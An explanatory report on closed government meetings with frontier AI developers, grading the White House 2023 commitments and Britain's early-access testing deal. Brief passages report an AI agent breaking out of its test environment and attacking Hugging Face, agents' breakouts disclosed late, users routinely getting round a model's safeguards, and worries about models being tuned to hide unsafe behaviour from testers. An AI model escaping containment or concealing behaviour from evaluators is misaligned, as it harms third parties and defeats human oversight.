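# Closed meetings between governments and AI developers on AI risk: who attends, what is discussed and what gets agreed

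## What these meetings are and how their formats differ

Since 2023, governments have repeatedly invited the heads of AI companies to private talks about the dangers of AI. The guests come mostly from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attend repeatedly. The talks are closed meetings, which means the press and public cannot follow the discussion, though a statement may come out later. The host's published account is called the readout. Sometimes the companies also sign a text, which usually contains voluntary commitments. These are public promises by a company to a government that no court or regulator can enforce as such.

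### Why governments and developers meet

Officials who want to regulate AI often do not know what there is to regulate. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Developers also have incentives to withhold important information. The main product of their spending is a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a work on legal disputes, lists other things that developers have and outsiders lack, including data, internal documentation of design decisions, specialised staff and technical infrastructure. Officials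 who obtain a model gain little unless they have someone who knows what to test it for.

The gap is widest for models that a company uses internally. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a law may apply only to models above a certain size or capability, but the regulator cannot demand the figures for either until it has shown that the law applies. Laws in California and New York narrow the gap by requiring large developers to submit confidential summaries of their risk assessments every quarter, though the companies still write the summaries themselves. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which officials have no visibility into development and a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any of them knew it existed.

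Nothing that bad has happened, but companies have been late to disclose incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other firms disclosed a series of breakouts by AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention), often weeks or months later and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Governments have tried to build their own knowledge. Britain founded a state institute to test advanced AI and so "minimise surprise", as the UK Government put it in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. Such an institute depends on pre-release access (the chance to test a model before the public can use it), which companies can refuse. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as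 Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

So heads of government ask the developers directly. On 28 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind. He pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace of progress worried them and what governments should do about it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham already had a written warning from his own institute but still wanted to hear from the people with the models.

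Companies want things that only a state can give. A government can pass laws or hold off from passing them, and it has public money. The British budget of 2026 put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. A government also has legitimacy, whereas a company has no mandate to decide alone how much danger the public should bear. Attending these meetings also gives companies an early say over the rules, which is the standing objection to holding them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a severe shortage of AI specialists in the US federal government and research on how the expertise that firms offer regulators is mixed with self-interest. A government short of experts therefore learns about the danger from companies it may have to restrain.

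### The risks on the agenda

The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) described risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats. Some of these are present harms, which today's AI systems already cause or could cause. One example is disinformation, such as a faked recording of a candidate that spreads two days before a vote. Bengio and colleagues found that, in experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, although the documented use of AI for manipulation was not yet widespread. Fraud and sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) are better documented. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions a study which found that 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialise in simulating the undressing of women.

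Bias and jobs usually come up together, as questions of fairness. An example of bias would be a recruitment program that marks down applicants from poor districts. On jobs, Bengio and colleagues saw no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Cyberattacks can fall anywhere on the scale. In November 2026 an attack forced services of Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. While the investigation was still running, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence of AI assistance, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

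Catastrophic risks are those that could cause mass casualties or comparable damage, such as an attack that shuts down a country's power grid for weeks. They also include biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The tests did not prove that the models would provide this help, and Bengio and colleagues add that the practical obstacles to obtaining a weapon remain hard to assess.

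Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop. The House of Lords Library distinguishes a passive form, in which people gradually stop overseeing the systems, from an active form, in which the systems undermine oversight. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases with no clear way of regaining control, and in February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause it. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack does not meet that definition, but it shows an agent doing serious damage that nobody had authorised.

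Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The evidence about existential risk from AI is largely argument and expert judgement. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would pose a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%. This estimate is his personal belief and isn't based on a record of past cases.

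When a host puts all of these risks on one agenda, participants have to weigh documented harms against forecasts. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a committee with Chinese and foreign members, found that crime, damage to public information and failures of critical systems had already caused considerable harm, but that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remained poorly understood. It recommended containing the frequent harms quickly and testing for the irreversible ones before deployment. The range of risks covered is also a choice. Bengio and colleagues left bias, privacy and copyright out of the 2026 edition of their report, though the 2025 edition had covered them.

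### Seven features of format

Format here means everything about a meeting that an organiser can set in advance. An invented country, Arvania, can show the seven settings.

These meetings differ first in their *host*, which affects who attends and what can be agreed. If Arvania's technology minister sends the invitations, the companies may send their heads of policy; if the prime minister does, their chief executives fly in. A parliamentary committee could also host. It can draft a bill, but it cannot order a ministry to open a testing laboratory.

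Meetings also differ in the *number in the room*. In an hour-long meeting between a prime minister and three chief executives, each person gets fifteen minutes, which is enough time to follow up on an evasive answer. With sixty people, each gets one minute, so they read out statements.

*Attendance* differs in who is left out as well as who is invited. Suppose Arvania invites the three largest developers but not the call-centre workers' union, the university's biosecurity group or a small firm that publishes its model weights for anyone to download. Nobody present then has a strong reason to bring up redundancies. A rule that all developers must keep their weights secret might pass without objection, because the one firm it would ruin is not there.

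These meetings vary in how secret they are. Arvania could conceal that a meeting took place, publish only the guest list, add a readout, or let cameras film the opening remarks before closing the meeting to the press. Even a full readout gives the public only the host's version, and a chief executive who remembers the meeting differently has to decide whether it is worth disputing publicly.

The breadth of the agenda affects what participants can usefully promise. If the only item is telephone fraud with cloned voices, a prime minister can ask each company to block the cloning of a voice without its owner's consent, and expect a yes or a no. A ninety-minute meeting that covers everything from fraud to human extinction will probably produce only a general statement about taking all risks seriously.

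The meetings also differ in who drafts the text and when. Arvania's officials might circulate a draft three weeks ahead. Company lawyers change "will" to "intend to", the officials reverse half of the changes, and by the day of the meeting the bargaining is over and the leaders are there to be photographed. Alternatively, the companies might bring their own text, which largely describes what they already do, or there might be no text until an official writes the readout that evening. An observer who knows only the date and the guest list cannot tell these very different meetings apart.

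Finally, the formats differ in *follow-up*. Arvania's prime minister can let the process end with the meeting, or she can name an official to check whether the promises are kept and schedule a second meeting in six months at which each company has to report. The Trump administration held a follow-up meeting on 3 December 2026, when officials and the companies that had signed its AI accord discussed implementation and set dates for some of the controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

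### Five levels of commitment

Readouts use "agreed" and "committed" for almost any outcome, so it helps to grade each outcome by how binding it is. The sample lines below all come from Arvania and concern safety frameworks, which are companies' published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them.

| Level | Sample line | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
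| 1. Topics discussed | "The prime minister and the companies discussed testing for dangerous capabilities." | Nobody has taken a position. |
| 2. Principle stated | "Developers should test for dangerous capabilities before they release a model." | A view about what is right, with no one undertaking to act. |
| 3. Action promised | "Each company will publish a safety framework." | An outsider can see whether it happens, but the company can always say "soon". |
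| 4. Action promised with a date and a check | "Each company will publish a safety framework by 1 March, and an external auditor will report publicly by 1 September on whether the company follows it." | After 1 March a missing framework is a broken promise, and someone other than the company examines whether it keeps to the text. |
| 5. Legal duty | "A developer that releases a model without a published safety framework must pay a fine." | The state can punish a breach. |

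An external auditor is an outside body that checks whether a company's controls work as it says they do.

Some wording looks stronger than it is. "We will work closely with the government on safety" reads like a promise to act, but no event would count as breaking it, so it belongs with the principles on level 2. A promise that has only a date or only a check stays on level 3. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which examined an early set of such promises, supports this distinction. It recommends that a commitment state its specific goal and the evidence that would show its completion, and warns that a public pledge can create an illusion of significant action where a company has changed nothing.

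The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) shows how the grading works. It came out of a meeting on 9 November 2026, when the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 heads of state and government, AI company leaders and researchers, in Paris and online. Macron then wrote that he had secured commitments from everyone, as NDTV reported in *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The call reaffirms a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building safe and useful AI, which is level 2. Developers also undertook to disclose known risks and to provide ways of interrupting their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), which is level 3. The French communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, so the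 call goes no higher. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the call lacked teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Macron and his critics can both be right, because the word "commitment" is so broad.

The scale measures how firmly an output binds, not how important it is. A level 3 promise to test whether models can help with biological weapons may matter far more than a legal duty to label synthetic images. Only a legislature, or a regulator with the necessary powers, can create a legal duty. The most a meeting's participants can do is help prepare one.

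### Which meetings count

The sections that follow treat a meeting as a case only if it met four conditions. A government or legislature hosted or sponsored it, AI developers took part, at least some of the discussion was closed, and it left an output that outsiders can trace, such as a signed text, a testing arrangement or a bill.

Eight cases result:

- the White House meetings of 2023
- the Downing Street meeting of May 2023
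- the US Senate's forums that autumn
- the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023
- the Seoul summit of May 2024 and its successors
- a group of meetings on single present harms
- the negotiation of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers
- the White House talks of 2026

The last of these include a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

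Several of the eight cases fit the definition only loosely. Legislators hosted the Senate forums, and unions and critics attended alongside the companies. The closed session with developers was a small part of the large Bletchley summit, and Seoul matters mainly for the company pledge that came out of it. The single-harm meetings are a group of related events, and some of the companies involved are not frontier developers. The European code fits least well because it came from a long drafting process with a law already behind it. It is included because that legal backing comes closest to allowing a comparison between voluntary requests to companies and legal requirements.

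Other meetings nearly qualified for the list of eight. In September 2026, King Charles III received leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the chip maker Nvidia at Dumfries House in Scotland and urged them to keep AI under control, as the Associated Press reported in *King Charles meets artificial intelligence leaders as safety concerns swirl* (2026). People from government also attended, but the host was a constitutional monarch who can neither regulate nor spend. Burnham's calls of 28 November produced no joint text. Macron's meeting produced a signed text but is left out because it took place in November 2026, too recently for there to be a record of what the signatories did about their promises.

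Because each case had to have a traceable output, the sample excludes meetings that ended in nothing or in something nobody wrote down, and there is no way to count them. The eight cases will therefore tend to make these meetings look more productive than they usually are. Even legislators may know little about them. After the Hugging Face attack, a UK parliamentary committee had to write to ministers to ask what discussions they had held with frontier developers about AI systems that bypass safety controls.

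## The White House, 2023: from a meeting of chief executives to eight written commitments

The earliest of the eight cases began on 4 May 2023, when US Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Eleven weeks later, seven companies accepted eight written commitments, and nine more had joined by July 2024. Their text is public and researchers later checked it phrase by phrase, so this case offers unusually good evidence about what companies do after such a meeting.

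### The meeting of 4 May

Ten officials took part, according to the readout the White House (2023) published the same day. Besides Harris, they included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan and White House Chief of Staff Jeff Zients. President Joe Biden dropped by to tell the executives that they had to make their products safe before releasing them. The readout describes part of the discussion as "frank and constructive" but doesn't attribute any remarks to individual executives.

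At the 4 May meeting, only officials were present to contradict the companies. The companies' critics had separate meetings later. Biden met eight technology experts from universities and advocacy groups on 20 June, according to press reports collected by the American Presidency Project, and Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July.

The readout lists risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (Harris, 2023) also warns of threats to security, civil rights and faith in democracy. The readout does not mention human extinction or loss of control, though "national security" is broad enough to include biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The group discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to test whether a system is safe, and how to protect systems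 from attackers.

The meeting produced little. Everyone agreed that safeguards needed more work, which is a principle (level 2). The executives also "committed to continue engaging" with the administration, which is also level 2 because almost any contact would satisfy it. Companies made a firmer promise outside the meeting during the same period. According to the law firm Akin's *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs*, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had independently committed to a public evaluation of AI systems.

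### Drafting and signing

By 9 June the administration and the companies were working on a text. Zients said in a podcast interview that the leading corporations were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023). Officials chose voluntary commitments partly because they feared that regulation would move too slowly to keep up with the technology.

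Between May and July, the companies asked for a further meeting on cybersecurity threats, which the White House hosted, and the administration consulted 20 other governments about the commitments, including Japan, the UK, Kenya and Chile. Both facts come from the July fact sheet, of which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* is an unofficial copy. It remains unclear who wrote the first draft or what the companies had removed from it, so a weak clause may have been the government's original proposal or the result of changes by the companies' lawyers.

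On 21 July the leaders of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI came to the White House for the announcement. Researchers at the think tank CNAS (2023) noted that these seven companies included most of the organisations with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier systems. Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, called the commitments "real" and "concrete" and added that managing the risk would require new laws, regulations and oversight. He spoke in front of reporters for about five minutes, and the company leaders then went into a closed meeting. That meeting cannot have shaped the text of the commitments, because the president had already announced them.

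Biden also told the audience that most of the leaders he had met in May were there again. All four companies from the May meeting were represented, but Amodei was the only one of their four chief executives on the White House's attendance list, which Smith (2023) passed on in *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023*. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI sent presidents instead.

Raimondo and Zients held another event on 12 September for eight more companies: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after launching its own set of AI features.

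### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full July text and groups the commitments under safety, security and trust. The last column below gives each commitment's grade on the five-level scale.

| Heading | Commitment | Risks covered | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1. Test models internally and with outside experts | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, bias | 3 |
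| Safety | 2. Share information with other companies and governments | Dangerous capabilities, attempts to get round safeguards | 2, but 3 for joining a forum |
| Security | 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Theft by hackers or staff, unauthorised release | 3 |
| Security | 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Unsafe behaviour that testing missed | 3 |
| Trust | 5. Mark AI-generated sound and images | Deception, including fraud and deepfakes | 3 |
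| Trust | 6. Publish reports on significant new models | Dangerous capabilities, unsuitable uses, bias | 3 |
| Trust | 7. Prioritise research on societal risks | Bias, loss of privacy, harm to children | 2 |
| Trust | 8. Use AI on society's greatest challenges | Mostly benefits, such as cancer detection | 2 |

The July commitments cover all three practical matters from the May meeting: openness (commitment 6), testing (commitment 1) and protection from attackers (commitments 3 and 4). The May discussion may have set this outline, or officials may have brought it to the meeting. In May the administration listed jobs among the risks, but in July the companies promised workers only support for education and training, under the last commitment. The language on catastrophic risk is more specific than in May, since the testing commitment names weapons and cyberattacks. The commitments don't mention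 loss of control as such. The closest items are tests of whether a model can copy itself and of what it can do when connected to other systems, including physical ones.

None of the eight commitments reaches level 4. Commitment 6 comes closest because every significant release within the text's scope should come with a report, so outsiders can at least notice when one is missing. But the company writes the report and may leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that it considers irresponsible to publish. The testing commitment is similar. It calls for red-teaming of each major release, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave, but it sets neither an amount of testing nor a result that would stop a release.

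In Commitment 5, companies promised to develop watermarks (hidden signals that identify AI-made content) or provenance data (a record of where content came from) for audio and visual content. The commitment sets no deadline for developing the mechanism, and the marking applies only to systems that a company introduces after developing it. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) included text among the things that companies would label, but the commitment does not cover text.

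Commitment 7 is weak for a different reason: it is too vague to count as more than a principle. Companies "commit generally" to empowering their safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children.

A scope clause in the written commitments limited pre-release testing to models more powerful than any then on the market. This limit was missing from the fact sheet that most journalists read, in which the companies committed to testing "their AI systems before their release".

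Commentators at the time disagreed about how the commitments would affect legislation. Axios observed that they fell well short of several bills in Congress and could give opponents a reason to delay those bills. The law firm DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) was more favourable, arguing that binding rules would take time anyway and that the commitments provided some accountability in the meantime. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Inflection and had just signed, called them a "small but positive first step", according to VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*. Within about three months, the administration issued an executive order, a president's instruction to federal agencies. This supports the view that the commitments were an interim measure where the president could act alone, but it does not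 settle whether they would delay bills in Congress.

### Which models the text covered

In the July text, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. These commitments therefore covered no model that was publicly available when the companies made them on 21 July 2023.

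Under this threshold, several companies in the September group could have signed without ever having a model in scope, because they had no prospect of overtaking GPT-4 soon. The September text, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), therefore compares a new model with the most advanced one the signing company itself has produced.

Suppose the strongest model on the market scores 100 for general capability and a small developer's best model scores 60. If the developer then builds a model that scores 70, the July wording doesn't commit it to any tests, because 70 is below 100, but the September wording does, because 70 is above 60. If it builds a cheaper model that scores 55, neither wording applies, even if millions of people use it. The two thresholds are the same for a company whose own best model is also the best on the market.

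The word "current" in the July text is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4, and the leading developers' later flagship models easily pass it. If it refers to the time of each new release, a company whose models are always slightly behind its strongest rival's never comes under the commitment. The text does not specify which reading applies, and the commitments created no body to decide.

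The September version covered more models but was weaker in places. Testing now had to be consistent with privacy law and contractual obligations. Companies were to give attention to weapons or cyber risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", a qualification absent from the July text. A new sentence stated that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role. These changes are reasonable for a firm such as Salesforce, which mostly sells business software, but they also give every signatory more ways to explain why it did not do something. It is unclear whether the new wording replaced the old for the original seven companies. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the July version.

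### Checking the companies against the text

Wang and colleagues published the most thorough check in August 2025. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text. For Commitment 3, for example, they asked whether a company describes how it protects its weights against attack, whether it has a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. They assessed 16 companies, which made 480 answers, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored every answer independently and agreed on 363, or about three in four. The whole team settled the others by discussion.

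The average company satisfied 53% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13% (four indicators). Since one indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points and the scorers initially disagreed on a quarter of the answers, the order of the top three means little, but the gap between first and last is too large to explain this way.

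Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the list. Amazon, for instance, described several rounds of testing but gave no evidence that it had tested whether its models could copy themselves. The same two companies were also the only ones credited with sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

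Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The study's abstract gives an average of 17% and lists 11 of the 16 companies at zero. With three indicators per company, that average means about eight positive answers out of 48. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have two each, and Amazon and Google have one each. The detailed tables show 11 positive answers, or 22.9%, because they give Palantir all three points, which leaves ten companies at zero, while the abstract counts Palantir among those with none. The overall average rounds to 53% either way, and in both versions most signatories had published nothing that satisfied the researchers on a matter the White House had called vital.

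That last qualification matters because the study counts silence as failure. A company that guards its weights closely but never discusses it gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that full openness about security could weaken it. They add that, apart from commitment 6, the companies never promised to publish evidence. This is slightly too generous, since under commitment 1 the companies also promised to disclose their testing procedures in the reports. Silence about red-teaming is therefore closer to a broken promise than silence about weights, which makes the low average for red-teaming (35%) more damaging than the even lower one for weight security.

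The scoring also errs in the companies' favour. The commitment to mark AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks by default. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Without those four indicators it would have 20 out of 26, or 77%, so the effect on a high scorer is small. Wang and colleagues did not apply the full-marks rule consistently. They note that protecting model weights makes little sense for companies that largely don't develop models, yet they gave those companies zeros for it. The standard for meeting vague promises was also low. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms hinders the detection of abuse.

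A more serious problem in judging whether the White House achieved something is that the study measures what companies disclosed at the end of 2024 but has no baseline from the spring of 2023. If OpenAI would have scored 70% before it signed, the commitments can account for at most a small part of its result. There is some reason to suspect this, because observers noted when the commitments came out that many companies already followed many of the practices, according to PYMNTS's *Apple Signs Biden Administration’s Commitment for AI Safety*. A researcher could score the same 30 indicators from documents published before May 2023 and add developers that never signed. If those developers improved as much as the signatories, signing probably contributed little.

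The pattern among the companies also has several possible explanations. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September ones 45%. The earlier signatories may have taken the matter more seriously. Their scores may also reflect outside guidance and greater resources, since six of the seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical guidance on such commitments, and most are large firms with staff to write long safety reports. The seventh, Inflection, did not belong to the forum and scored 37%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early was not enough. Apple's low score also needs a correction for time, since Apple had five months to produce evidence and the July group had seventeen.

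An earlier check by *MIT Technology Review* gave similar results. On the first anniversary of the commitments, the magazine asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six answered. Wang and colleagues report that it found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and public reporting. Its weakness is the opposite of the later study's, because it relies on what companies chose to tell a journalist. Companies can overstate their compliance. Salesforce, for example, cited its reward programme for people who find security flaws as proof that it kept commitment 4, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

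Besides specific goals and evidence of completion, Wang and colleagues recommend two changes. Future commitments should be tailored to each company, so that a firm selling software built on other people's models does not sign the same promises as one that trains its own. The public should also be able to verify the commitments, for instance through a report six months later on what each company did for each one. The researchers say the 2024 commitments on sexual images reflect some of this advice.

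The last recommendation would have helped most in 2023. A six-month report would have reduced the problem of silence, and requiring companies to describe their starting point in it would have supplied the missing baseline. Anthropic has shown that part of this is feasible by publishing a page that matches its actions to each promise. But that page is the company's own account, and the commitments would need an outside check to reach level 4.

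### After the executive order

Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on the commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). By July 2024 federal agencies had completed every task due in the order's first 270 days. The AI Safety Institute had published draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models, and the energy department had expanded its tools for testing whether models endanger critical infrastructure. Some of this work strengthened the government's own ability to examine AI, which companies could not undo by abandoning their commitments.

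Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This did not end the commitments, which were separate promises by the companies, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid them. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Voluntary Commitments to US Government from Companies developing Artificial Intelligence Systems*, lists their status as "adopted".

The commitments last, by their own terms, until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The text does not specify whose regulations, so a company could argue that a Californian or European law has already released it from some of the commitments, and nobody has the authority to settle this. There is no evidence yet on whether the companies' behaviour changed after the revocation, because Wang and colleagues' data end a few weeks before it. The text never named an official to receive reports or check on progress. Once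 the administration that had secured the promises was gone, a company could drop a less visible practice, such as its programme against insider threats, without having to tell anyone.

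## Downing Street, May 2023: three chief executives and a promise of early access

On 24 May 2023, twenty days after the first White House meeting, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met three chief executives at 10 Downing Street. They were Altman and Amodei, who had both attended the White House meeting, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The meeting led to a promise that British officials could examine the companies' models early. More than three years later, Britain still tests advanced AI under voluntary arrangements that began with this promise.

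### The meeting and the joint statement

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), published twenty months later, gives the most detailed account of the meeting. After a photograph in Sunak's private office, the group moved to the cabinet room next door. Sunak and his officials sat on one side of the table, opposite the executives and some of their advisers. They talked politely about what AI could do for the British economy until Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. He invited them to an AI safety summit that Britain was planning for November. All three executives also agreed to give the British government access to their latest models before release, so that a new taskforce of officials could test the models for dangers.

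The joint statement the UK Government published that day contains much less and does not mention access to models. The participants discussed risks from disinformation to existential threats, which the White House readout of 4 May had not mentioned. They also discussed voluntary safety measures that the companies were considering. The executives agreed to help the government keep up with the technology and to work closely with the taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. Both agreements are principles (level 2).

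Besides Sunak and the heads of the three companies, the statement names only the technology secretary, Chloe Smith. It lists no independent scientists, trade unions or civil society groups, and, as in Washington, only officials were present to dispute what the companies said.

The statement may leave out the promise for an innocent reason, since the government negotiated the promise's wording with the companies and Sunak announced it 19 days after the meeting. Still, anyone grading the meeting by its official statement would have put it at level 2 and missed its main result. The same caution applies to the official account of Sunak's meeting on 26 May with Sundar Pichai, who runs Google DeepMind's parent company. The UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) records only that they "agreed to remain in touch" about safe AI development.

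### The declaration Sunak asked about

One detail in TIME's account conflicts with the published dates. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that Sunak wanted to know why the executives had signed a worrying declaration arguing that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. This matches a one-sentence statement, signed by all three executives, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside those two dangers. But the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is dated 30 May, six days after the meeting.

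Sunak may have known about the statement in advance. The centre confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so the executives could easily have signed before 24 May, although the press release does not date the signatures. Or TIME's sources may have confused the meeting with a later conversation. Sunak is unlikely to have meant an earlier open letter calling for a pause in AI development, because Altman had criticised that letter and not signed it, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) reported.

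The mismatch is a reason for caution about who said what on the day, but it casts little doubt on the promise, which Sunak confirmed in public. The claim that the executives agreed in the cabinet room to give access, rather than in the weeks of negotiation that followed, also rests on TIME's account.

### What "early or priority access" meant

Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, announced on 12 June that the three companies had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". This promises an action, so it reaches level 3, but only just. "Early" could mean two months before release or two days. "Priority" need not mean before release, so a company could claim to have kept its word by putting British researchers at the front of the queue the day after launch. The wording is therefore weaker than the pre-release access that TIME says the executives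 agreed to in May.

Sunak did not specify which models the promise covered, how long the government could keep testing them or what would happen if it found a danger. A week later, TNW's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. A small team in Downing Street was trying to work this out too. The companies might hand over the model weights, or move their models onto government computers secure enough for questions about nuclear secrets. Or they might just send a link to a model on their own servers, where their staff could watch the tests.

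The government asked for the models' weights, which would have let its researchers study the inside of a model as well as its answers. The companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from hackers. A company that gave its weights to one government would also find it harder to refuse the next, democratic or not. That same summer, the White House was getting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to promise better protection for unreleased weights, so the British request conflicted with what the US government wanted from the same companies.

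Officials dropped the request once they realised that they could run their tests through a chat interface. They conceded privately that asking had been a mistake. TIME presents the episode as an early lesson in who held power, because officials decided that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than winning the argument. That is fair, but the government also could not yet have used the weights. In January 2025 its testers still lacked the infrastructure and expertise to examine those of leading models. Geoffrey Irving, their chief scientist, told TIME that some of the experiments needed for more confidence in a model could probably be run only at the companies. He did not rule out asking for the weights again.

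Because the tests ran on company servers, some researchers worried that employees who saw the government's questions could adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. The companies therefore agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers would keep classified information out of the models and ask about harmless substitutes. Irving gave the example that a model that can give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one. The compromise protected both sides' secrets, but because the companies owned the servers, the government would have had trouble checking that nobody kept logs.

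### Delivery up to 2025

In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The Bletchley summit that month produced a statement on testing, and Sunak welcomed the companies' agreement there to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain had. He expected the institute to be ready to assess the next generation of models before their deployment in 2024, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister’s speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The arrangement was voluntary, although UKTN (2023) could not tell whether it was binding. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having committed to it.

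The missing terms caused friction in early 2024. *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, published by The Verge Today, cites a Financial Times report that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta pressed the institute to clarify how long its tests would take and what would follow if it found risks. No policy prevented a company from releasing a model that had done badly in the tests. The official language also became more modest. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that leading companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations", which does not commit them to giving access before release.

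By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each company from the Downing Street meeting had therefore given it early access at least once. Three out of 16 is a small share, but the total may include models that were already public when the institute began its work.

Two of TIME's sources said that tests of Gemini Ultra found no significant risks that were previously unknown. British and American testers found that a version of Claude beat every other model they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research, and that users could routinely get round its safeguards. It is harder to find out what the companies did about such results, because the institute often keeps both the results and the companies' responses confidential, citing security and intellectual property.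 The institute also does not certify models as safe, because, as Irving explained, the science is too weak to rule out every risk.

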